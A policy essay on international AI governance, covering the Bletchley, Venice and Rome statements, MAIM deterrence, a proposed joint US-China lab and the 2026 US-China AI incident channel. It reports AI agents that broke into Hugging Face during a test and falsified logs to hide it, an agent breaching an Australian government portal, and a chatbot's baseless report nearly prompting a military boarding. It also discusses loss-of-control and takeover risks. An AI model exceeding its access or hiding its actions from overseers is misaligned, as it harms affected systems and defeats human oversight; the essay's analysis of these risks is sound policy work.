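At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the United States, China and other governments agreed in general terms that AI's risks need international cooperation, but their declaration set no limit on any model. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* gives one of the Bletchley summit's aims as putting the science of frontier AI risk on a more rigorous footing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), twenty-eight countries and the European Union launched an international scientific report.

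The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 asked for much more. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), they urged states to keep safety research separate from their competition over capabilities. Developers of the most capable models would have to make a quantitative case that a system was safe before deploying it. Governments would register models and prepare for emergencies together, and might close their markets to developers that broke the rules. Governments and philanthropists would also pay into research funds, which would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development.

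The Rome Declaration of July 2026 goes further still. CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and former political leaders signed it. The text, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), asks for a slowdown backed by verification and says that no government should permit AI systems to improve themselves fully automatically unless people can monitor and halt them.

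| Text | Who adopted it | Key phrase | Who did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | AI risks are "inherently international in nature" | Russia |
| Venice statement, 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | "recognize AI safety as a global public good" | Any government |
| Rome Declaration, 2026 | Laureates and other individuals | "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" | Any serving government |

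No governments back the texts that make the most demanding proposals. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, notes that experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended the Rome meeting, but their attendance did not commit their employers. She quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who thinks the declaration's practical value will depend on whether governments turn it into rules.

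Unofficial statements can eventually influence policy. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* introduces the Venice meeting with Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's 1955 manifesto against nuclear weapons, which the signatories in Rome also quoted. Gorbachev later counted both men among the sources of his new thinking. But their influence took thirty years to reach Soviet policy, which is probably too long for AI.

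Government summits on AI moved away from catastrophic risk after Bletchley. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit, whereas the Bletchley summit had "safety" in its title. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that many international initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

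China's global AI governance plan of July 2025, a proposal with no other signatories, calls AI itself an international public good. This is a different claim from the one made in Venice, and a weaker one, because companies can charge for access to a model and governments can block the sale of chips. That makes AI closer to what economists call a club good, which members share and others can be excluded from. The Chinese phrase makes more sense as an argument for wider access to AI and against American export controls.

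The UN General Assembly has since set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution, so governments did not have to sign a treaty. The panel can give every country the same evidence, which is a public good, but neither body can make a developer do anything. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes a "guiding and coordinating role" for the panel, though mainly in explaining AI science to the public.

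### A compact among the buyers

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, has proposed a way for countries without frontier developers to exert pressure. The group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), launched in Geneva in July, calls for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. The compact would cover AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and irreversible loss of control. Countries would keep their own laws but agree on definitions, minimum safeguards and joint responses. The proposal relies on the weakest-link argument. According to the summary published by ICT4Peace, a regulatory failure in one jurisdiction could have consequences for every other.

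At the launch, the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, suggested that countries could agree to treat models above a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 training operations as high-risk. They could also develop common tests and keep a register of dangerous incidents. The heads of several international organisations, including the Red Cross federation and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, offered support.

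The plan's most original idea is for countries that import AI to use their power as buyers. A country could demand certificates or insurance before allowing a system onto its market, and several countries acting together could refuse unsafe systems. Speakers at the launch suggested using minerals as leverage too. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade in a similar way. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out and, from 1990, compensated developing countries that joined for their extra costs. Barrett credits this combination with persuading them to join.

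Import rules should work fairly well against products that help criminals. They would do much less to prevent a loss of control, because a system can escape before anyone offers it for sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so no import rule in Brazil or South Africa would have stopped them. Importing countries also have less leverage over American and Chinese developers that can sell to large markets at home.

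GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that governments are already converging. China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks, and Brazil and South Korea have passed laws. This is good evidence that governments with very different political systems worry about similar dangers, but weaker evidence that they would accept the same limits, which would burden the leading developers far more than the importers.

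### Who pays?

Blomquist and colleagues take seriously the idea that AI safety is a global public good, but raise several objections. One is that safety research can also make models more capable. Companies may also present capability research as safety research, a practice known as "safety-washing". A government that fears its rival's AI more than it fears an accident will see little public benefit in sharing either kind of research.

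Much safety work is also private. If companies had to give away every result, they would have less reason to pay for the research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) answers that some safety advances bring little competitive advantage, and points out that Boeing and Airbus share safety information. This seems right for incident reports and testing standards, but less convincing for a method that makes a model reliable enough to run a customer's business, since that reliability is part of what the company sells.

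Calling AI safety a global public good can also obscure who should bear the burden of providing it. Safety may come to be treated as everyone's duty, although a few companies create most of the danger. Blomquist and colleagues warn that this could weaken the accountability of those companies and their governments. Developing countries made a similar complaint in the climate negotiations, where they feared that uniform limits would slow their growth. Negotiators responded by including the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the UN climate convention.

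Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries compensated poorer ones for giving up harmful chemicals. With frontier AI, the countries whose behaviour has to change are among the most powerful in the world, so the same arrangement would have poorer countries paying American and Chinese developers to be careful. It makes more sense to treat a careless developer as a polluter that should pay for the risk it creates. The Rome signatories moved in this direction by asking that developers be liable when their models break the developers' published principles.

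### Free-riding and fear

If an AI agreement stalled, a public-goods economist would suspect free-riding, in which each government wants safety but hopes the other will provide it. An advocate of common security would instead suspect that each government fears what the other could do to it while it restrains its own AI development.

If free-riding were the only obstacle to AI safety, the American and Chinese governments would both accept a donor's offer to pay for every safety measure in their countries. But even with that offer, Chinese officials might still keep American inspectors out of their data centres for fear that they were looking for targets, and American officials might still refuse to pause training if they expected China to pull ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union could both support the smallpox campaign during the Cold War because healthier children in one country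 posed little threat to the other.

*Why cooperate?*, Barrett's 2007 book on global public goods, has a chapter on "mutual restraint" separate from those on best, total and weakest efforts. An agreement to stop training larger models is a case of mutual restraint. A country that keeps to it mainly risks losing its position relative to other countries, and a donor can't easily compensate for that loss.

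The two explanations overlap. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a state may spend too little on safety because it fears that its rival is putting the same resources into offensive AI. In that case, fear causes what looks like free-riding. They also count a low risk of world war as a global public good, and they include arms control treaties and confidence-building measures among the ways to supply it. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly never used the term "global public good", but it came closer to the Palme Commission when it rejected the belief that "lasting security can be built on fear".

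For most countries, AI safety is close to a pure public good. Kenya or Chile would benefit from American and Chinese restraint without giving up a frontier programme of its own, and could reasonably contribute to monitoring and research. The United States and China would benefit too, but each would have to accept a risk from the other to do so.

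## Could common security replace deterrence in restraining AI?

If the United States and China each held back on frontier AI, each would want some protection in case the other did not. A government can threaten to punish or disable a rival that cheats. It can also try to make cheating less useful and hard to hide. In the 1980s, supporters of common security disagreed about whether the threat was necessary, and people who worry about AI now disagree about much the same thing.

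### Three answers from the 1980s

In September 1983 SIPRI held a conference to examine common security critically. SIPRI was not a neutral host, since two of the speakers, Egon Bahr and the economic historian Emma Rothschild, sat on its governing board, according to its *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1984). But the papers took very different approaches to deterrence. Allan Krass called his "The death of deterrence". Thomas Schelling, who had done as much as anyone to develop the theory of deterrence, wrote on common security and the limitation of war. Rothschild wrote on the relationship between common security and deterrence, and Stanley Hoffmann discussed the concept of common security.

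The public was divided too. In a poll of nine countries that October, 31% of respondents wanted some kind of unilateral step on nuclear weapons, while 45% favoured a nuclear balance.

One answer to the conference's question was that deterrence must be abandoned because it keeps growing. An essay in The New York Review of Books from about the same time makes this case against the Reagan administration's defence plans. Deterrence begins as a simple threat to do something unbearable to anyone who attacks. Officials then have to decide what counts as an attack, what the rival would find unbearable, and how certain the rival must be that it will happen. Their answers depend on technology and psychology, which keep changing, partly because of what the officials decide to build, so they never feel that they have enough. Although the administration said neither side could win a nuclear war, it planned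 to triple spending on strategic communications, from $320 million in 1982 to $971 million in 1984, so that commanders could keep giving orders during one.

Schelling's writing supports a different answer, that rivals who deter each other can still cooperate to make the stand-off safer. In a Cold War essay reprinted decades later in *Daedalus*, Schelling (2005) argued that a Soviet gain was not always an American loss. Both countries could lose, so both had reason to cooperate unless Moscow had already decided to attack. He thought military programmes could not guarantee safety from nuclear war and that even modest improvements through cooperation were welcome.

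The third answer combines the two policies, so common security would depend on a small nuclear threat. *Common security, non-provocative defence, and the future of Western Europe* (1987) warns that writers were using "common security" for so many purposes that it might become an empty phrase. It argues that the most logical way to put the idea into practice is to combine minimum deterrence, meaning only enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, with what this report calls non-offensive defence.

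That combination is harder to maintain than it sounds. In the 1970s the United States held back some improvements to its missiles to avoid threatening the Soviet Union with a sudden disarming strike. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, later complained that this restraint had made the American deterrent less effective. Officials responsible for deterrence may see the restraint that reassures a rival as a weakness.

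### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal for deterrence in AI. It argues that a state bidding for AI dominance could lose control of its system and endanger everyone, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Either way, the rivals have a reason to stop the project before it is finished, by means that range from covert interference to physical attacks on data centres.

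They call the resulting stand-off MAIM, and they think it already exists, without any signed agreement, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. But they accept that keeping it stable would take some care. Governments would tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build AI facilities far from cities, and allow each other some view into their data centres.

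MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but its threat is closer to a preventive strike than to retaliation. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and doesn't have to act if nobody attacks. Under MAIM, a government has to act against a project that has not yet harmed anyone, based on its own guess about where the project is heading.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention two nuclear-age precedents for such a strike. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The US government apparently decided that a nuclear-armed China was less dangerous than an attack on it. Anyone planning a bid for superintelligence could conclude that the threat might be a bluff.

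If MAIM's threat did work, a government that still wanted superintelligence would have to build it in a way its rival could tolerate, presumably more slowly and under observation. The two governments would have to negotiate what counted as tolerable, including how fast the project could go and who could observe it, because the threat alone can't determine those terms. Negotiating them would require each government to consider what frightens the other, which would be close to practising common security.

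Hendrycks and colleagues combine deterrence with two other policies. The first is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and preventing misuse. This suits rival states because none of them wants terrorists to have an AI that can design pathogens. The second is for each state to grow stronger, for example by making its own chips and adopting AI weapons. This second policy is in tension with MAIM, because a country that doubles its supply of chips to help its economy may look to other countries as if it is preparing a bid for dominance.

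### How well would the threat work?

Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 6, winning at 10, and having its project disabled by a rival at −2. If *p* is the chance that the rival finds and disables the project, trying to win is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 10 − 12*p*. The government holds back when this is less than 6, which happens when *p* is above one in three, so even a fairly unreliable threat is enough to deter it.

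If the government instead believes that winning is worth 100, because the winner would dominate the world, *p* has to exceed 92%. The threat is therefore weakest against the leaders it is meant to deter. It works better on them if sabotage might lead to war. If war is worth −100 to the government that made the bid, and every disabled bid leads to war, *p* only has to exceed 47%. So MAIM can deter leaders who believe superintelligence would let them dominate the world, but largely through the risk of war.

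It is also unclear what should set it off. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can overpower its rivals in most ways but not disarm their nuclear forces, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it can also disarm those forces. An AI cyberweapon that could wreck a country's power grid and water supply would give a state subnuclear dominance, and China might not wait for a rival to gain a strategic monopoly before acting. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems" of AI, which have no clean technical solution. The officials are therefore left with the same questions that nuclear planners kept answering with more weapons.

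False alarms are a bigger worry. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival starts a secret bid. Intelligence agencies would notice a real bid 90% of the time, but would also report one in 5% of the years without one. About 73% of alarms would then be false (0.049/(0.018 + 0.049)), and the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be about 40%.

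A government that knew these odds might wait for better evidence, but then it would risk acting too late against a real bid. The threat of sabotage would also make the evidence worse, because a laboratory that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its work and tell fewer people about it, including people who might have noticed a safety problem.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that frightened governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a theory about it, so it is better for them to discuss limits beforehand. I think this is right about the limits, since a government that knows which actions would provoke an attack can choose to avoid them. But it is a much weaker reason to make sabotage the main restraint.

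### Avoiding the race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want to keep governments from racing at all. They firmly support cooperation and are more hesitant in supporting deterrence, allowing that "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" could help. Both policies can discourage a rival from racing, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation because it also has other benefits.

Their list of possible catastrophes shows how much a threat of sabotage leaves out:

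- A misaligned AI, one that does not act as its makers intend, takes power.
- Someone misuses an AI that does obey its owner.
- A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival's project.
- Rapid changes weaken one part of society after another until they collapse together.
- People hand over more and more decisions to obedient AI systems until they no longer control the outcome.

MAIM mainly addresses the first two, by stopping the project that might cause them. It makes the third more likely if anyone misjudges how the victim of sabotage will respond. The last two can happen without a bid for dominance, so a rival watching for one might see nothing to sabotage. Agreements between governments would not automatically prevent them either, because competition between companies could cause them within one country.

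Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take seriously the argument that AI development should move quickly because safety researchers need to study the most advanced systems and may eventually need those systems to help with their work. If so, any form of restraint hinders safety research. An agreed slowdown could reduce this harm by letting researchers keep working with existing models, whereas sabotage might also destroy the safety work.

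### Taking away the prize

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two countries build advanced AI together. They reject disarmament because a country that gave up advanced AI would lose its medical and economic benefits, whereas giving up missiles frees money for schools or hospitals. A model is also only computer code, so the leading country can give its rival a copy at almost no cost.

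Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the new laboratory the best researchers and the largest stock of chips in the world. It would produce one base model and adapt it separately for each country. A promise by each country to share its best model would not be enough, because either could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. With the merged laboratory, neither government would have to fear falling behind as long as nobody else had a better model.

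Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a country gets 4 from racing alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. The joint laboratory is meant to prevent either country from getting the 4. If a country expects less than 3 from racing alone, its best response to a rival that holds back is to hold back too, and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

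But the plan still leaves a credibility problem, because each government has to believe that the other isn't hiding a better laboratory. Merging OpenAI and DeepSeek would leave many skilled researchers at other companies, and a country with its own copy of the joint model could try to improve it in secret, so it would not have to start from behind. Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint laboratory's size to keep it ahead. That makes cheating harder, but they offer no way to detect it.

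The need to stay ahead also undermines the caution that is one of the plan's main attractions. Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to be more careful because neither country would be hurrying to beat the other. But the laboratory keeps its partners safe from each other only while it has the best model. If Google or a third country were catching up, it would have to speed up or stop providing that safety. The two governments could solve this by limiting every other developer, but they would then need much of the inspection that the laboratory was supposed to make unnecessary.

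Splitting the computing power is even harder. Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to have roughly equal amounts for running the model, since a model is little use to a country that can run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival runs. Suppose the United States has 80 of every 100 units of that computing power and China has 20. To make them equal, Washington would have to hand over 30 units or switch off 60. American export controls exist to prevent such a transfer, and no American company would volunteer to switch off its chips. The countries would also have to rebalance as they built more chips.

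Inspectors could check the split with the kind of chip accounting that Miles Brundage proposes, but they would have to track how chips are used as well as who owns them, because many chips that run a model can also help train its successor. If a country with 50 units put 5 of them into a secret project, inspectors would need to account for more than 90% of the chips' work to notice.

Goldstein and Salib compare AI to invading aliens, recalling that during a break in the 1985 Geneva summit, Reagan asked Gorbachev whether their countries would join forces against such an invasion, and Gorbachev agreed. The comparison explains why rivals might want to cooperate, but aliens would have come from outside and threatened both countries at once. An American or Chinese laboratory would be building the AI, and its government might expect to control it.

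Even so, a smaller joint laboratory could usefully test models for loss of control or develop ways to verify an agreement. Neither task requires owning the world's best model. However, such a laboratory would not remove the rewards for building the most advanced AI first.

### Instead of deterrence, after it or alongside it

The three positions below come from the nuclear debate, and applying them to AI is an inference.

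| Position | What restrains a state that defects? | What happens after a false alarm? | Which risks does it leave largely untouched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common security instead of deterrence | Inspection, the loss of shared benefits, and the other side resuming its own work | Officials ask questions and inspect | A secret project that succeeds before the other side can respond |
| Common security after deterrence | The threat of sabotage, until inspection can take over | At first, possibly an attack on a harmless project | Accidents that happen before the two sides begin to cooperate |
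| Common security alongside deterrence | Inspection, with sabotage in reserve | Inspection, if both sides are willing to wait for it | Accidents in projects that both sides consider acceptable |

The Olof Palme International Center, International Peace Bureau and International Trade Union Confederation come closest to the first position on nuclear weapons, holding that cooperation can provide security where deterrence has failed. For AI, the great advantage of cooperation is that mistakes do little harm. If an alarm turns out to be false, the accused country has lost some time and perhaps a few secrets, but nobody has attacked it.

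Even under this position, a government that says "if you resume training, so will we" is practising deterrence in the ordinary sense, though it gives up the threat to attack. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly a government that cheats could gain a decisive lead, which is the breakout problem that worries realists.

Moving from deterrence to common security is appealing because it requires no trust at the start. Bahr expected a similar sequence in Europe, with information coming first and arms cuts later. But the United States and Russia never completed the change with nuclear weapons, and with AI they might have years rather than decades to do it. Deterrence could also make common security harder to reach, because laboratories that have spent years hiding from saboteurs will not find it easy to admit inspectors who may work for the same government as the saboteurs.

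Combining deterrence with common security seems the most realistic option for the United States and China. Neither is likely to renounce sabotage in a way the other would believe, but they could still agree to investigate alarms before acting. In the invented example, about 27% of alarms were real. If inspections confirmed 95% of the real alarms and wrongly confirmed 10% of the false ones, about 78% of confirmed alarms would be real, though more than one in five would still be false.

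A UN group of experts worked out a procedure for a similar problem in October 1983, when governments were trading accusations about chemical and biological weapons. As SIPRI describes it, an investigation would ideally start within 24 hours. The investigators would report how far the evidence supported the accusation, and dissenting investigators could have their views recorded. If the country where the attack had reportedly happened refused them entry, they would look for evidence in a neighbouring country, for example from refugees. A procedure for AI could copy the deadline and the recorded dissent, but investigators who were refused entry would have more trouble, because a secret training run leaves little evidence in neighbouring countries.

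Rivals that keep the option of sabotage would also need to protect the means of watching each other. In 1983 the Netherlands argued that states should declare satellites inviolable because weapons that could destroy them were destabilising. The United States and China could similarly promise never to interfere with agreed monitoring equipment in data centres. But the equipment, and the people who install it, could reveal how to attack the building. The arrangement would be safer if monitors needed to know less about a site to count its chips.

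None of this does much about an accident inside a project that nobody wants to attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own test, and no foreign government had been threatening that project because it saw a bid for world dominance. A rival's threats can discourage carelessness only if the rival can see it, and carelessness is harder to see than a large data centre. Even an honest inspector who found the permitted number of chips would not know whether the model running on them was about to misbehave.

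Common security has more to offer here if it includes incident reports, shared safety tests and help for the less careful laboratory. Governments could adopt these measures without first giving up their threats, but each would have to tell the other about its failures. Officials would be reluctant to do so if they expected the other side to treat a reported failure as grounds for sabotage. A promise not to use such reports to justify an attack would therefore be worth having even between governments that still deterred each other in every other way.

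## How far do the US–China AI agreements of 2026 go?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents, and to hold a regular dialogue about AI. In November, according to the American treasury secretary, their leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Common security suggests asking whether each government treats the other's safety as part of its own, whether both have accepted limits, whether each can see more of what the other is doing, and whether the obligations apply equally to both.

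### One sentence in 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first extended meeting on AI risks in Geneva in 2024. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser at the time, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting produced no significant results, though the two sides identified risks that needed more work.

Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan says this was because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so Beijing would visibly break with Moscow by agreeing to it. Sullivan has an interest in making the statement look hard-won. But if he is right about Russia, Washington can learn a little more about Chinese intentions from the statement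 than its wording suggests, because Beijing risked annoying a partner to make it.

### Two names for one dialogue

The 2026 agreements came much faster. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York for trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry counts part of that round, held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, as their first dialogue on AI. Both governments announced an agreement within a week, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington.

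According to the Chinese foreign ministry, the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to create a "China-US AI Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The White House fact sheet lists the same two items, but calls them a channel for "SI incidents" and the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". According to the fact sheet, both sides also agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text kept "AI", as did China's English-language account of the leaders' next meeting, in November.

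This may be harmless, since Trump uses the term for AI in general, but it could matter when an official has to decide whether an ordinary chatbot's mistake is an "SI incident".

The link to trade talks has helped so far. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the US trade representative said chip export controls were not on the agenda. On 8 September three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "distillation", which means training a model on answers from someone else's model. China responded to the accusation but still came to the talks. Both governments were in effect following the Palme Commission's advice not to let other disputes stop arms talks. But the same two men lead the talks on AI and on trade, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could lose the forum where it is held.

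### What the channel is for

The channel's main purpose is to deal with AI agents that break into real systems. VOA cites reporting that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and falsified logs that would have revealed their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but a Chinese ministry that found an American agent in its network might well suspect one. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. He considers a hotline a step in the right direction.

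Huxiu's commentator suggests another origin for the channel. He relays a CNN report that in spring 2026, during the conflict with Iran, American intelligence analysts used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The only evidence linking this case to the channel is that CNN published the story two days before the New York talks. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has connected the two.

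Even if the case had nothing to do with the agreement, it is useful because it is unclear whether the channel would cover it. No agent escaped and no computer in China was affected. The danger came from American officers believing a false report, and the US government could have called off the boarding without telling China anything.

### Which incidents, and who answers?

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same Straits Times article, asks whether the text covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Bessent has said either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would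 happen after an alert.

Analysts have offered their own definitions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This threshold is much lower, because it would include intrusions that cause no damage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks anything involving nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

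A channel for reporting AI incidents needs some threshold, because serious cases would be hard to spot if it carried every one. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026 alone, according to Huxiu. That is about ten a day worldwide, and most were presumably minor.

The choice of threshold also favours one side or the other. The best-known break-ins of 2026 involved American AI agents, so most of the first admissions through a channel for accidents might be American. American officials complain more about people using Chinese models in cyberattacks, and may want the channel to cover that too. Huxiu reports that the two sides have not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and that Beijing insists on reciprocity so that Washington cannot set the definition alone.

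Triolo adds that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Even then, companies could report only the incidents they knew about. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By then, Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

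An invented example shows why such delays matter. Suppose 10% of American AI intrusions into Chinese systems are deliberate attacks and the rest are accidents. Washington promptly reports 80% of the accidents and falsely reports 20% of the attacks as accidents. When Beijing receives a notice, the chance of an attack falls from 10% to 0.02/0.74, or about 3%. When it finds an intrusion without having received a notice, the chance rises to 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. An unreported accident would therefore look about three times as suspicious as it would without the channel. This could happen even if Washington hid nothing, because a company might not yet have noticed what its agents were doing.

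No public document specifies what a notice must contain. To prove that an intrusion was an accident, a company might have to reveal the agent's instructions and logs, from which the rival could also learn how the agent got in. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he wanted a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would be valuable because it could help prevent incidents, while an incident channel is used only after something has gone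 wrong.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had made a more specific agreement. According to The Straits Times, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

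The first version would cover a drone choosing its target, while the second might allow it if a person had ordered the operation. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, so outsiders can't check which version is right. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike.

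How far the agreements go matters because both armed forces want AI partly for its speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and the human involved might only be pressing a button.

| Agreement | Where it appears | What it limits | How the other side could check |
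|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | A joint statement | AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | No agreed method |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments' texts | Nothing | By turning up |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments' texts | Nothing | By comparing notices with the intrusions it finds |
| Humans in major military operations, November 2026 | Bessent's account | AI launching major operations alone | No method announced |

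Reporting through the incident channel can be partly checked. If an American agent enters a Chinese network, it leaves traces there, so Beijing could sometimes discover that Washington had failed to report it. But Beijing would have to take Washington's word about an agent that misbehaves inside an American laboratory, because the incident would leave no traces in China.

### The chip controls of 16 November

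Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting Chinese firms' remote access to certain advanced chips and servers in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia processor China could still buy under licence, that Chinese firms had ordered few, and that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own.

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. On 1 December a commerce ministry spokesperson called the restrictions an attempt to suppress China's AI development (HK01, 2026).

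The United States imposes these controls on China, whereas common security would call for limits that both countries accept. An American official could fairly reply that Washington has no duty to rent its rival computers for building cyberweapons, and that the September texts don't mention chips. Still, the controls are the only measure discussed here that is likely to slow AI development, and China did not agree to them.

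Chip controls may also make a later agreement harder to verify. A foreign data centre that rents chips to a Chinese company can record how much computing power the company uses, but not after the company moves its work to domestic chips in China. Miles Brundage's proposal to account for computing power depends on knowing where the advanced chips are, so controls that push China towards its own supply could leave more chips uncounted.

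### Does either side accept the other's security?

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, made the clearest American attempt at reassurance on 1 December, when he said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" or regime change (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Brundage and Werner had advised Washington to say something like this.

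Colby also said that Washington would "insist on a favorable balance of power" in the region, an ambition the Palme Commission asked rivals to give up in favor of parity. Colby holds that China can be safe while America stays ahead. Beijing has little reason to believe this about AI after Trump said that whoever wins AI wins. Bessent has likewise said that the agreement on military decisions does not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

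Neither leader has accepted a limit on how fast or how far his country develops AI. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The agreements do better on reciprocity, at least formally, since both countries have the same right to use the channel and take part in the dialogue.

The two armed forces have gone further on ships and aircraft than the two governments have on AI. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The AI channel has no public rules to review. Even the weak Helsinki measures of 1975 set a troop threshold for when a government should announce an exercise.

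The military talks are also moving slowly. Beijing revealed after the September summit that the two countries were working on a memorandum on preventing accidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Officials met for two days in early November, but the memorandum was still unfinished at the start of December, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

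### A first step, or as far as it goes?

Some analysts see the agreements as a beginning. Sisson thinks even a modest one could provide a foundation for more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". (Sullivan, who spent more than a year on one sentence, writes that with the Chinese government there is no such thing.)

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, suspects that the September results are already close to the most the US–China relationship can accommodate. He also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Such a measure can build some confidence without leading to limits on anyone's AI. Chan, too, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

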